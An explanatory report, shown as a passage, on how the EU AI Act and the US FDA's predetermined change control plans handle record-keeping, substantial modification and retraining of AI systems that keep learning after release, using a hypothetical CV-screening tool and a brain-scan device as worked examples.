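# Record-keeping rules for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

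## How AI systems change after release and what the law wants recorded

Some AI systems keep changing after release through continual learning, which is any process that uses new data to change how a released system turns inputs into outputs. The term covers both a model that its maker retrains every month and one that adjusts itself after each case. A locked model keeps the same parameters (the numbers, set in training, that it uses to compute its outputs) until its maker releases a new version.

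Product law was developed for things that do not change by themselves. A manufacturer shows that a design meets the requirements, sells it and keeps a file on it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies much the same method to software, although its drafters knew that software may change. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, ties adaptiveness to self-learning that lets a system "change while in use". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that an adapted system may give different results from its predecessor for the same inputs. They also interpret "may" to mean that self-learning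 is optional, so a locked model can fall under the Act too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool for screening job applications. The tool reads each CV, scores it against the vacancy and ranks the applicants. Once a month the company retrains the model on recent applications and what recruiters did with them, and the new version replaces the old one for every customer. An applicant ranked low in March might rank high in April with the same CV.

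### Five kinds of change

The screening tool changes by scheduled retraining. The maker gathers new data, computes new parameters, tests them and swaps them in, so the parameters stay fixed between updates. Retraining can change a model's performance even when the new data closely resemble the old. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on growing data from one hospital, and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. The new patients were so similar to the earlier ones that the team's measure of drift stayed at zero, yet sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, went from 0.723 in the first version to 0.753 in the sixth. When the team added a batch from a second hospital, sensitivity rose to 0.809, while specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model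 correctly identifies, fell from 0.929 to 0.881. The team deliberately chose an ordinary model to demonstrate its monitoring software, so the figures should not be used to draw clinical conclusions, but they do show that retraining changes the model's answer for some of the same patients.

Automatic updating from each new case also changes the parameters, but there is no release, and no version number unless someone designs the system to issue one. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) describes methods by which large language models learn from users' feedback while in service. Practice in hospitals is more cautious. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform on which radiologists label and correct new scans, and the model then retrains on those cases in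 near real time. The guide discourages retraining without this human review.

Adapting a system to one site or patient sometimes changes its parameters, as further training on a hospital's own scans does, and sometimes changes only a setting, such as the score at which an alarm sounds. Either way, one product name then covers several systems that behave differently. If the screening company tuned a separate copy for each large employer, the version number alone would not identify which system scored a given CV.

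A system's stored memory or reference data can grow without changing its parameters. A hiring tool might compare each new CV with stored CVs from people the employer later hired, and each hire would add a CV to the store. An assistant built on a language model might save notes from earlier cases and read them before the next. Language models can pick up a task from examples in their instructions, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, so behaviour can shift substantially without any change to the parameters. An auditor who compared the model files from May and June would find them identical and could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

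The last kind of change comes from outside the maker's organisation. Many AI products run on a language model that another company operates, and that supplier may replace the model with a newer one. All the underlying model's parameters then change at once, even though the product's maker has not changed its own code. The maker may also have no copy of the old parameters, since many leading models are proprietary and customers reach them only through the supplier's service. Article 25(4) of the AI Act as amended, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the official text, requires a supplier and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Article 25(4) does not expressly mention notice before a model changes, so a maker that depends on such notice would do well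 to include it in the agreement.

Tracking parameters alone is therefore not enough, because an output depends on the whole system state: parameters, settings, instructions, stored memory, reference data and connected tools. The term "self-learning" is also too narrow. It describes automatic updating well but a supplier's replacement of a model badly, and it is doubtful whether it covers monthly retraining by the maker. The label matters little for record-keeping, because the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems whether or not they adapt. Whether a change counts as a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, also does not depend on who or what made it.

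### Why most medical AI stays locked

Medicine has the longest experience of regulating this kind of software, and regulators and makers there have mostly avoided the problem by keeping the model fixed. Afdideh and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation.

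The reasons are largely regulatory. Gilbert, Pimenta and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Improvement of Digital Health Applications Linked to Real-World Performance Monitoring*, judged that rigid change control made it effectively impossible to market a compliant device that learns in real time. They attributed this rigidity to general conventions of device design, saw no evidence to support it, and argued that a programmer's change is inherently no safer than a change from retraining. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* reviews European device standards and finds no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after certification. It suggests that this gap may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning in devices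 in use. The FDA has since introduced predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make changes the agency has authorised in advance without repeated submissions.

The public record contains little detail about how makers have retrained their systems. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 101 AI devices that had received updates in the United States. The most common update, in 55 of them, added a new prediction task. Makers reported retraining on new data for only six devices, and gave the amount of data for only three of those. For one product that analyses lung scans, the description amounts to "additional training data was added". A doctor would learn almost nothing from this about why the updated product read a scan differently. The count covers only what makers reported, so it may miss some retraining, and it predates the FDA's 2025 guidance on change plans.

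A hiring tool has no device regulator, and nothing in the AI Act's definition obliges its maker to lock the model.

### Who owes the records

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. The company that sells the screening tool is the provider, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruitment is both a provider and a deployer.

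The detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists product laws, including the EU's medical device rules. According to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, an AI component of a product under those laws is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III lists uses, and its point 4(a), in the Future of Life Institute's edition, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

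The screening tool clearly falls within that wording. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a ranking, such as a top five. The Commission classes it as high-risk, even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A system that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk, because that is a narrow procedural task. Citing the Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

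Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the legal requirements. The system as it stood then is the assessed baseline, and anyone judging a later change must compare the changed system with it. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to another recital of the amending regulation. The provider of the screening tool therefore carries out its own assessment, and its files may be the only evidence of the baseline.

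### Logs, technical documentation and change records

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a running system. *Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of keeping one throughout their lifetime. For the screening tool, an entry might hold the time, an identifier for the CV, the score and the rank. People can use the log to establish what happened in one case or across many.

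Technical documentation is the provider's written description of the system's design, testing and planned changes. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to draw it up before release and keep it up to date. It is meant to demonstrate compliance to authorities and to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess certain products. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. *Annex IV*, in the same edition, sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, training data, test reports and arrangements for human oversight. The documentation describes how the screening tool works and how well it did in tests, but contains nothing about individual applicants.

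Change records connect the two by showing which system was running at the time of an event and how it differed from the one before. The Act has no single document called a change record, so a provider has to assemble one from the documents that separate provisions require, most of them in Annex IV. The documentation must identify the version and its relation to earlier versions. It must describe in detail any pre-determined changes, meaning those the provider planned and had assessed in advance, and it must describe the "relevant changes made by the provider to the system through its lifecycle". Where a notified body has approved changes, the provider must also keep the documents on them available to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the Act.

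The phrase "made by the provider" fits monthly retraining well. It fits less well when a supplier replaces the underlying model, and least well when a system rewrites its own parameters after each case. One could argue that, in law, the provider makes all these changes because it chose the design and the supplier. That reading seems safer to work from, but the annex does not state it or define "relevant".

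*Recital 71*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, explains why the Act requires both documentation and logs. It states that information on how a system was developed and how it performs throughout its lifetime is essential for traceability, checking compliance and monitoring. Traceability here means being able to follow an output back to the inputs, the system state and the people that produced it.

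### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties, including logging and technical documentation, do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. In the recitals, the legislators explain that technical standards, common specifications, guidance, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, and conclude that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification. They do not cite difficulty with systems that keep learning.

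Systems already on the market get a further concession. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act's requirements apply to a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The screening company could release its tool in November 2027 and keep retraining it every month. Neither the article nor its recital settles whether new parameters in an otherwise unaltered system count as a significant change in design. A company that relied on the concession would need to show what each month's retraining had altered, so it would have a reason to start keeping change records before the law requires them.

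### An accurate entry about a vanished system

Suppose the tool gives an applicant 41 out of 100 on 14 March and the employer rejects her. On 1 April the company installs new parameters and deletes the old ones. In September she asks why she failed, and the company runs the same CV through the current model, which gives it 63. Both scores are genuine and the March log entry is accurate, but the version of the model that the entry describes no longer exists.

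The other records are of limited help. If the company has kept its technical documentation up to date, that documentation describes the September system, and updates may have overwritten the description of the March one unless the company also kept the old text. The change records show that a March version existed and, if they are detailed enough, what data went into it. Annex IV's list does not expressly require a stored copy of the parameters.

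Monthly retraining is also a fairly simple case, since it produces only twelve versions a year. A tool that updated itself on every CV would have changed with each applicant, and a tool that called a supplier's model might have scored the applicant using parameters that the tool's own provider never held.

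## Deciding whether a change needs a new EU assessment

When the screening company replaced its March model with the April one, it also had to decide whether its original conformity assessment still covered the tool. A company that retrains monthly has to make this decision every month. If the April model's new parameters amount to a substantial modification, the AI Act treats that version as a new system, which needs a new assessment. If they don't, the original assessment still applies and the company only has to keep its documentation current.

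### The test in order

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) contains the rule on new assessments. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains how the two fit together. As a series of questions, the test runs like this:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
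2. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data governance and human oversight? Or does it alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed? Either effect makes the change substantial.
3. Does the system continue to learn after release? Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider pre-determined them in the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

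The third question overlaps with the first, since a pre-determined change is also a foreseen one, but it matters because it shows how much foresight the provider of a learning system needs. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, exempts only changes that the provider has pre-determined and assessed at the time of the conformity assessment. A provider who wrote in the file only that the system would be retrained monthly would arguably have foreseen the new parameters, but would not have fixed how far performance may move, so there would be nothing to assess. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks.

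The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording, like the term "self-learning", may not cover monthly retraining, at least if engineers choose the data and approve each release. A provider that retrains this way could still rely on the first question, and the point in Annex IV on pre-determined changes is not limited to systems that adapt automatically. It seems safest to meet the stricter conditions of the third question whether the system adapts automatically or engineers retrain it.

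The word "affect" is harder to interpret. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, whereas the recital covers one that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Neither text makes clear whether an improvement counts. Schnurr includes changes that lead a system to meet its requirements "to a different degree", which on its face includes a rise in accuracy as well as a fall. The wording does not rule out requiring a new assessment because a tool has improved, though that would be odd.

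The answer also determines who must carry out the new assessment. If an employer substantially modifies a tool it has bought, Article 25(1)(b) makes the employer the provider of the modified system. The original provider must then cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access. According to Schnurr, however, the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider's change records could therefore unknowingly omit the modification that matters most to one employer's applicants.

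### Writing the change down in advance

A provider that wants to rely on a pre-determined change needs the evidence before release. Two points of Annex IV, in the European Commission's edition, set out what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(f) requires a description of the pre-determined changes that covers the system's performance and the technical solutions that keep it compliant throughout. Point 2(g) requires the testing procedures, the data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It also requires test reports, dated and signed by the responsible people, that cover the pre-determined changes as well.

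A provider can test the procedure that will produce next year's model, even though the model itself can't be tested yet. The screening company could take a model from two years ago, retrain it month by month on the applications that arrived, and measure how much its results changed. The following entry, with invented figures, shows how the company might record this test in its technical documentation.

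| Part of the entry | Sample wording |
| --- | --- |
| Planned change, point 2(f) | On the first day of each month the provider retrains the ranking model on the latest twelve months of applications and installs the new version for all customers. |
| What stays the same | The model design, the types of data in use, the intended purpose, the scoring weights and the range of permitted cut-offs remain as assessed. |
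| Limits on performance | On a reference set of 5,000 CVs, the tool agrees with a panel of recruiters in at least 90% of cases (assessed baseline: 92%). Accuracy for women, for men and for each age band stays within 3 points of its own baseline. |
| How the system stays compliant | The provider tests every new version against these limits before release. If a version fails, the previous one stays in service and the compliance manager records the reason. |
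| Tests in advance, point 2(g) | The provider rehearsed the procedure on 24 past months. Accuracy stayed between 90.6% and 92.8%, and no group moved more than 2.1 points from its baseline. The head of testing signed and dated the report. |
| Outside this entry | A different underlying model, a new type of data or a new group of jobs requires a separate decision on substantial modification. |

Groups have separate limits because an overall figure can hide a large change for one group. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants, a 15-point fall in the tool's accuracy for that group lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

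Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment. A broad entry means fewer new assessments later. Point 2(g) limits this freedom somewhat, because the provider must test and sign for each kind of change it adds to the entry. An entry that permitted "improvements to the model from time to time" would cover almost anything, but it would be hard to support with a test report.

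### Routine updates and harder cases

In Schnurr's first example, a retailer buys a screening tool whose initial assessment covered ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. Its HR department also uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them, because the purpose has moved to a second use listed in Annex III and the new data and video feature may change the risks. When he considers variations with only one change each, most of the answers are less certain.

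**Retraining on fresh data.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. If there is an entry like the sample above and the results stay within its limits, monthly retraining is clearly not a substantial modification. Without such an entry, the answer depends on whether the shift affects compliance, and the Act sets no figure for that. Schnurr suggests that guidance should ask whether accuracy or properties such as bias have changed significantly. That test helps with a large shift but doesn't settle whether a fall of one or two points for one age group counts.

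**Changed scoring weights.** Suppose the tool gives a weight of 60% to experience and 40% to qualifications. An applicant with 80 points for experience and 50 for qualifications scores 68, and another with 55 and 80 scores 65. If the employer swaps the weights, the first applicant drops to 62 and the second rises to 70, so their order reverses even though the employer has not changed the code or the training data. Schnurr treats such an adjustment, made through the vendor's configuration screen, as an open case. The vendor must have expected customers to use the screen, but may not have assessed the effects of their changes. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe what the system optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. New weights could make that description wrong, which is a reason to treat an unassessed change of weights as substantial.

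**A lower shortlist cut-off.** Schnurr puts lowering the cut-off in the same variant as changing the weights, but it is easier to deal with. If the employer lowers the cut-off from 67 to 60 under the original weights, both applicants reach the shortlist and neither score changes. The tool will wrongly reject fewer people and wrongly shortlist more, and the balance between these errors may differ between groups. A provider can test several cut-offs before release and record a permitted range, as the sample entry does. A change within that range is then clearly foreseen, but whether a change outside it counts as foreseen is an open question. The vendor would do well to block values outside the range on the configuration screen, since the employer could otherwise become the provider of a high-risk system by choosing one.

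**A swapped underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose language model inside the tool with a newer version, and the tool's predictive accuracy changes significantly. For Schnurr, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the update was anticipated in the initial assessment or falls under the exception for systems that continue to learn. The case for the exception looks weak, because the old model was replaced and did not itself adapt. The initial assessment may cover the swap if the provider documented a replacement procedure and rehearsed it with earlier versions of the supplier's model, though it is unclear whether such a rehearsal is enough for a model that did not yet exist. If the provider planned nothing and accuracy has clearly fallen, it is hard to argue that the change is not substantial.

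**More kinds of jobs.** The retailer keeps the tool as it is but uses it for every vacancy, including head-office posts. Schnurr finds cases ambiguous when a purpose expands within a single use listed in Annex III, and wants guidance on how significant the expansion must be to require a new assessment. The wording of Article 3(23) arguably answers this already, because it refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Here that purpose was ranking people for entry-level retail jobs, and nobody has tested whether the tool can rank applicants for head-office jobs such as accounting.

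**A hospital risk score that feeds other systems.** Four AI systems from different vendors support a hospital's surgical patients. The first estimates a patient's risk of major complications and of death within 30 days. The second uses that score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The fourth helps allocate beds, partly based on the third system's output. The first vendor now recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, under a change plan it declared in advance. The score becomes more accurate for elderly people.

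On its own, this update probably falls outside the definition. Its effect on the other systems is uncertain. A patient who used to count as high risk may now count as low risk, and the alarm system will then wait longer before it alerts a nurse, even though the alarm system's vendor has changed nothing. Schnurr warns that the downstream systems may be receiving scores outside the range their vendors validated them for.

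One possible answer is to treat the chain as one system. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, reads them as requiring components that together influence a decision to be classified jointly. The draft is about whether a system is high-risk, so applying it to modifications would extend it. Even then, the chain would have no assessed baseline, because each hospital system was assessed only on its own. The same gap arises with general-purpose AI agents. Device law also has its own rules on changes, which the vendors would have to check separately.

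Software companies often test a new version on some live users before releasing it to everyone. The screening company, for example, might send one CV in twenty to its April model. Schnurr explains that this could count either as research on a future version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. This is much less of a concern for a provider whose change is already within its assessed plan.

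### No guidelines yet

The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply the provisions on substantial modification. *Article 96*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended Act, sets no date for them, though it sets a date of 1 August 2027 for new guidelines on avoiding duplication with the product laws in Annex I. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft of the guidelines on substantial modification. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, the Portuguese government's list of the Act's supporting instruments, gives publication or consultation dates for several other sets of guidelines but none for these.

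Technical standards do not fill the gap either. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Schnurr proposes that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. He also wants them to distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation using the system. Providers could easily overlook organisational changes. For example, if an employer's recruiters who used to read every low-ranked CV stopped doing so, human oversight would change even though the software stayed the same.

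For now, the closest official guidance comes from neighbouring product law. The Blue Guide, a Commission notice of 2022 on EU product rules, contains the older test on which the AI Act's concept draws. As Schnurr summarises it, a modified product counts as new if three things are true:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
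- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen;
- someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

The second condition makes the Blue Guide's test narrower than the AI Act's. If unplanned retraining raised the screening tool's accuracy and harmed no group, the Blue Guide would give little reason to call the result a new product, but under Article 3(23) one could still argue that the change affects compliance. The Blue Guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial change, it does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change did not affect. If the same holds under the AI Act, a provider that swapped the underlying model would have to test its accuracy again but could reuse documents such as the description of the user interface.

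The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, structures its definition of substantial modification almost exactly as the AI Act does. It covers a change after release that affects compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed. Guidance does exist for this law. The European Commission published the final, non-binding version on 27 July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). It includes 67 practical examples and covers substantial modification, among other subjects.

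Under the earlier draft, which Schnurr discusses, the test is whether a software update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The factors include new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. The law firm Linklaters notes that the draft calls for case-by-case judgement and that whoever makes or commissions a substantial change becomes the manufacturer. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final version partly because it makes routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy duties.

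Schnurr finds the method more useful for the AI Act than the thresholds, since the Cyber Resilience Act covers only security. A security fix also differs from retraining in that it usually closes a known vulnerability, so an engineer can state which risk it reduces. Retraining changes many applicants' scores at once, and only testing will show which have risen or fallen.

### Small losses that add up

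Suppose the screening company had instead allowed each version to be at most 2 points less accurate than the one before, and had then released five updates that each lost 1.5 points.

| Version | Accuracy | Compared with previous version | Compared with assessed baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessed baseline | 92.0% | – | – |
| First update | 90.5% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Second update | 89.0% | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
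| Third update | 87.5% | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Fourth update | 86.0% | −1.5 points | −6.0 points |
| Fifth update | 84.5% | −1.5 points | −7.5 points |

Every update meets the company's rule and every monthly report records a pass, but the number of CVs the tool gets wrong has risen from 8 in a hundred to 15.5. If the company applies the same 2-point limit to the assessed baseline, the second update fails, at 89.0% accuracy. The company then has to keep the first update in service, find out what went wrong with the training, or carry out a new assessment at the lower accuracy.

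Comparing a version with the baseline also makes it easier to tell a real decline from chance. If the company tested each version on a fresh sample of 1,000 CVs, two equally accurate versions would differ by 1.5 points or more in over a fifth of comparisons. An engineer could therefore reasonably dismiss each of the five 1.5-point losses as noise, but the combined 7.5-point gap would be far too large to dismiss.

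The Act's wording supports this approach, because Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment and not to the latest release. However, the provider has to keep the baseline model as well as the 92% figure. A fixed set of test CVs goes out of date as jobs change, and when the company replaces it, it will need to run the baseline model on the new set.

The rule also does not protect individual results. The baseline model misjudges 8% of CVs, and a version at the permitted minimum misjudges 10%. If the two versions misjudge different CVs, they disagree on 18% of applicants, yet the company stays within its overall limit.

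Each new assessment resets the baseline for judging later changes. This is a weakness for hiring tools, because their providers assess themselves. A provider could in principle accept a slightly worse tool every year, with a new assessment each time. The main obstacles would be the Act's accuracy requirement and any authority that asked to see the full series of assessments.

### Periodic reassessment and its cost

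Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission department preparing the guidelines, could consider a periodic reassessment of whether updates that are each too small to count as a substantial modification have together become one. He offers this as an option in case a permissive approach to single updates would undermine the rule, and does not say how often it should happen.

A baseline limit on accuracy already catches the five losses in the example. Periodic reassessment would add most where the changes differ in kind. Over a year, the screening company might retrain twelve times while an employer adjusts the weights within their range, lowers the cut-off and cuts the time recruiters spend on each CV. Each change may pass its own check, but no single metric covers the combination.

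The argument against it is the additional compliance work, which Schnurr himself says has to be weighed against the benefit. He also argues that frequent updating is a normal part of building AI systems. Providers might stop improving their products if they feared new obligations after every improvement. He would therefore generally leave routine changes outside the regime, and notes that the Act's post-market monitoring duties, which require providers to keep collecting and analyzing performance data, apply anyway.

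CERRE discloses that the paper's series received support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and that these members are not responsible for the content. Companies that build or use AI have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification, so readers may want to discount the argument about burden a little. The proposed backstop, however, would create work for them.

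The amount of work would depend largely on the provider's records. A provider that tests every version against the assessed baseline and keeps the results could review a year of changes from its existing files. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one and deletes the old parameters would first have to reconstruct the baseline, which might not be possible.

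## Writing a change plan for a medical device in the United States

The screening company can set the limits on its own retraining without outside approval, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States usually needs the FDA to approve its limits first. The FDA authorises them together with the device, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without asking again.

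### When a change needs a new submission

A device that needs FDA review before sale takes one of three routes. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and generally applies to the riskiest devices, such as implants that keep a patient alive.

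The route also determines which later changes need a new submission, according to the FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The maker of a 510(k) device needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. The test for a PMA device is broader, covering any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

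Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in the brain on emergency head scans and alerts a doctor when it finds any. The FDA cleared it under the 510(k) route, and the company wants to retrain it twice a year on scans from more hospitals. Retraining could change which bleeds the software finds, so without a PCCP each round would probably need a new 510(k). If the company only changed a menu colour, it would not need a new 510(k) and would record the change in its quality system, the documented procedures under which it designs and corrects its products. The guidance reserves PCCPs for changes that would otherwise need a submission, so the plan would not include the menu change.

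Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) lets a maker change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get authorisation for an inadequate device by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

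Section 515C also limits what other makers can use as a predicate. They must compare a new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent, much like the five small losses in the screening tool. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. The original version therefore still matters legally after hospitals stop using it, which gives its maker a reason to keep a working copy.

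### From discussion paper to guidance

The FDA first described PCCPs in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress added section 515C to the Act on 29 December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. The final version widened the scope from machine learning to all AI-enabled devices. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has since finalised a document on how other agencies may adopt such plans.

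The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the new text as covering the contents of a plan, the three review routes, labelling and quality duties, and the changes that still need a submission. The December 2024 text covers the same subjects. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) mentions only one difference, the removal of references to Biden-era AI policy. A maker should still work from the 2025 text, since its wording may differ in smaller ways.

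The FDA's guidance is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law, though the FDA still decides whether to authorise the plan.

### Describing the changes

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. In the description, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The brain-scan company could write that it will retrain the model twice a year on the same type of scan, to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity (the share of bleeds the model finds).

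The FDA considers three types of change potentially suitable:

- better measured performance, for example through retraining on new data from the same patient population;
- new sources of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or limited new inputs such as the patient's age;
- certain changes in use, such as a performance claim for a subgroup of the patients whom the device already covers.

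Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is meant for) too hard to assess in advance, though it allows for exceptions. Its hypothetical examples show which changes it would accept and which it would not.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
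| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original device. | The retrained model can also predict a crisis before it starts, and the maker wants to claim this. |
| Skin-lesion analysis | The software runs on more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications. | The software uses a heat-sensing camera, or patients use it without a doctor. |
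| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Retraining raises sensitivity, and the software accepts images from more X-ray machines. | The maker adds detection of collapsed lungs, trained on the same images. |
| Ultrasound assistant for the shoulder | Retraining improves both sensitivity and specificity. | The maker claims better performance in a subgroup of children that the plan did not mention. |

In the alarm example, retraining gave the model an ability its maker had not planned. The FDA's answer is about the new claim. It is less clear whether the maker could release the same model without making that claim.

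The description must also state how each change will reach users. A manual update involves some human review or approval before the new version goes into service, while software installs an automatic update itself. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and says that boundaries on how far such updates can go "may be helpful". The law firm Ropes & Gray describes this more strongly, as a recommendation. The agency also advises makers to discuss automatic updates with it before they submit a plan. Ropes & Gray warns that such individual advice could be inconsistent between companies and might deter some of them.

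A uniform update gives every customer the same new version, while a site-specific update creates different versions for different hospitals or even patients. The plan must explain which local conditions justify a site-specific update, and each site then needs its own change history. In an FDA example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, and installs the result only at the sites where it applies.

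### Writing the protocol

The modification protocol describes how the maker will produce, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into four parts: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It recommends including a table that links every planned change to its methods in each part.

**Data management.** The brain-scan company would explain where new scans come from, who decides whether a scan really shows a bleed, and how it will keep test scans away from the engineers who train the model. Test data should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply training data. The company also has to explain how each version's data relate to those of earlier versions. The FDA asks whether the maker will remove obsolete data and by what criteria. A company that deletes old training data may be unable to rebuild the old model for a later investigation.

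The retraining part of the plan lists which components may change and what triggers retraining, such as a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift. If the maker plans to change the model's architecture as well as its parameters, it should justify each such change.

**Performance evaluation.** The maker sets its measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. The first comparison catches small losses that add up over several updates, and the second shows the change in performance that users will notice.

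**Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will install the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor performance afterwards. The FDA also lists questions for the maker to consider, several of which bear on old decisions. They include how users will see version information when they review an output, and whether there is a plan to return devices to an earlier version. Others are whether the maker will rerun old patient data on the updated model, and whether it will tell anyone if the new result differs in a clinically meaningful way. A hospital might well want to know, for example, that the new software detects a bleed on a scan that the old software passed as clear. The guidance does not prescribe answers to these questions.

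### An acceptance rule in numbers

Suppose the brain-scan company writes this rule into its protocol: a new version passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its sensitivity, calculated by the Wilson method, exceeds 88%. The bound allows for luck in the choice of test patients. If the software finds a proportion p of the bleeds in n patients who have one, the Wilson lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

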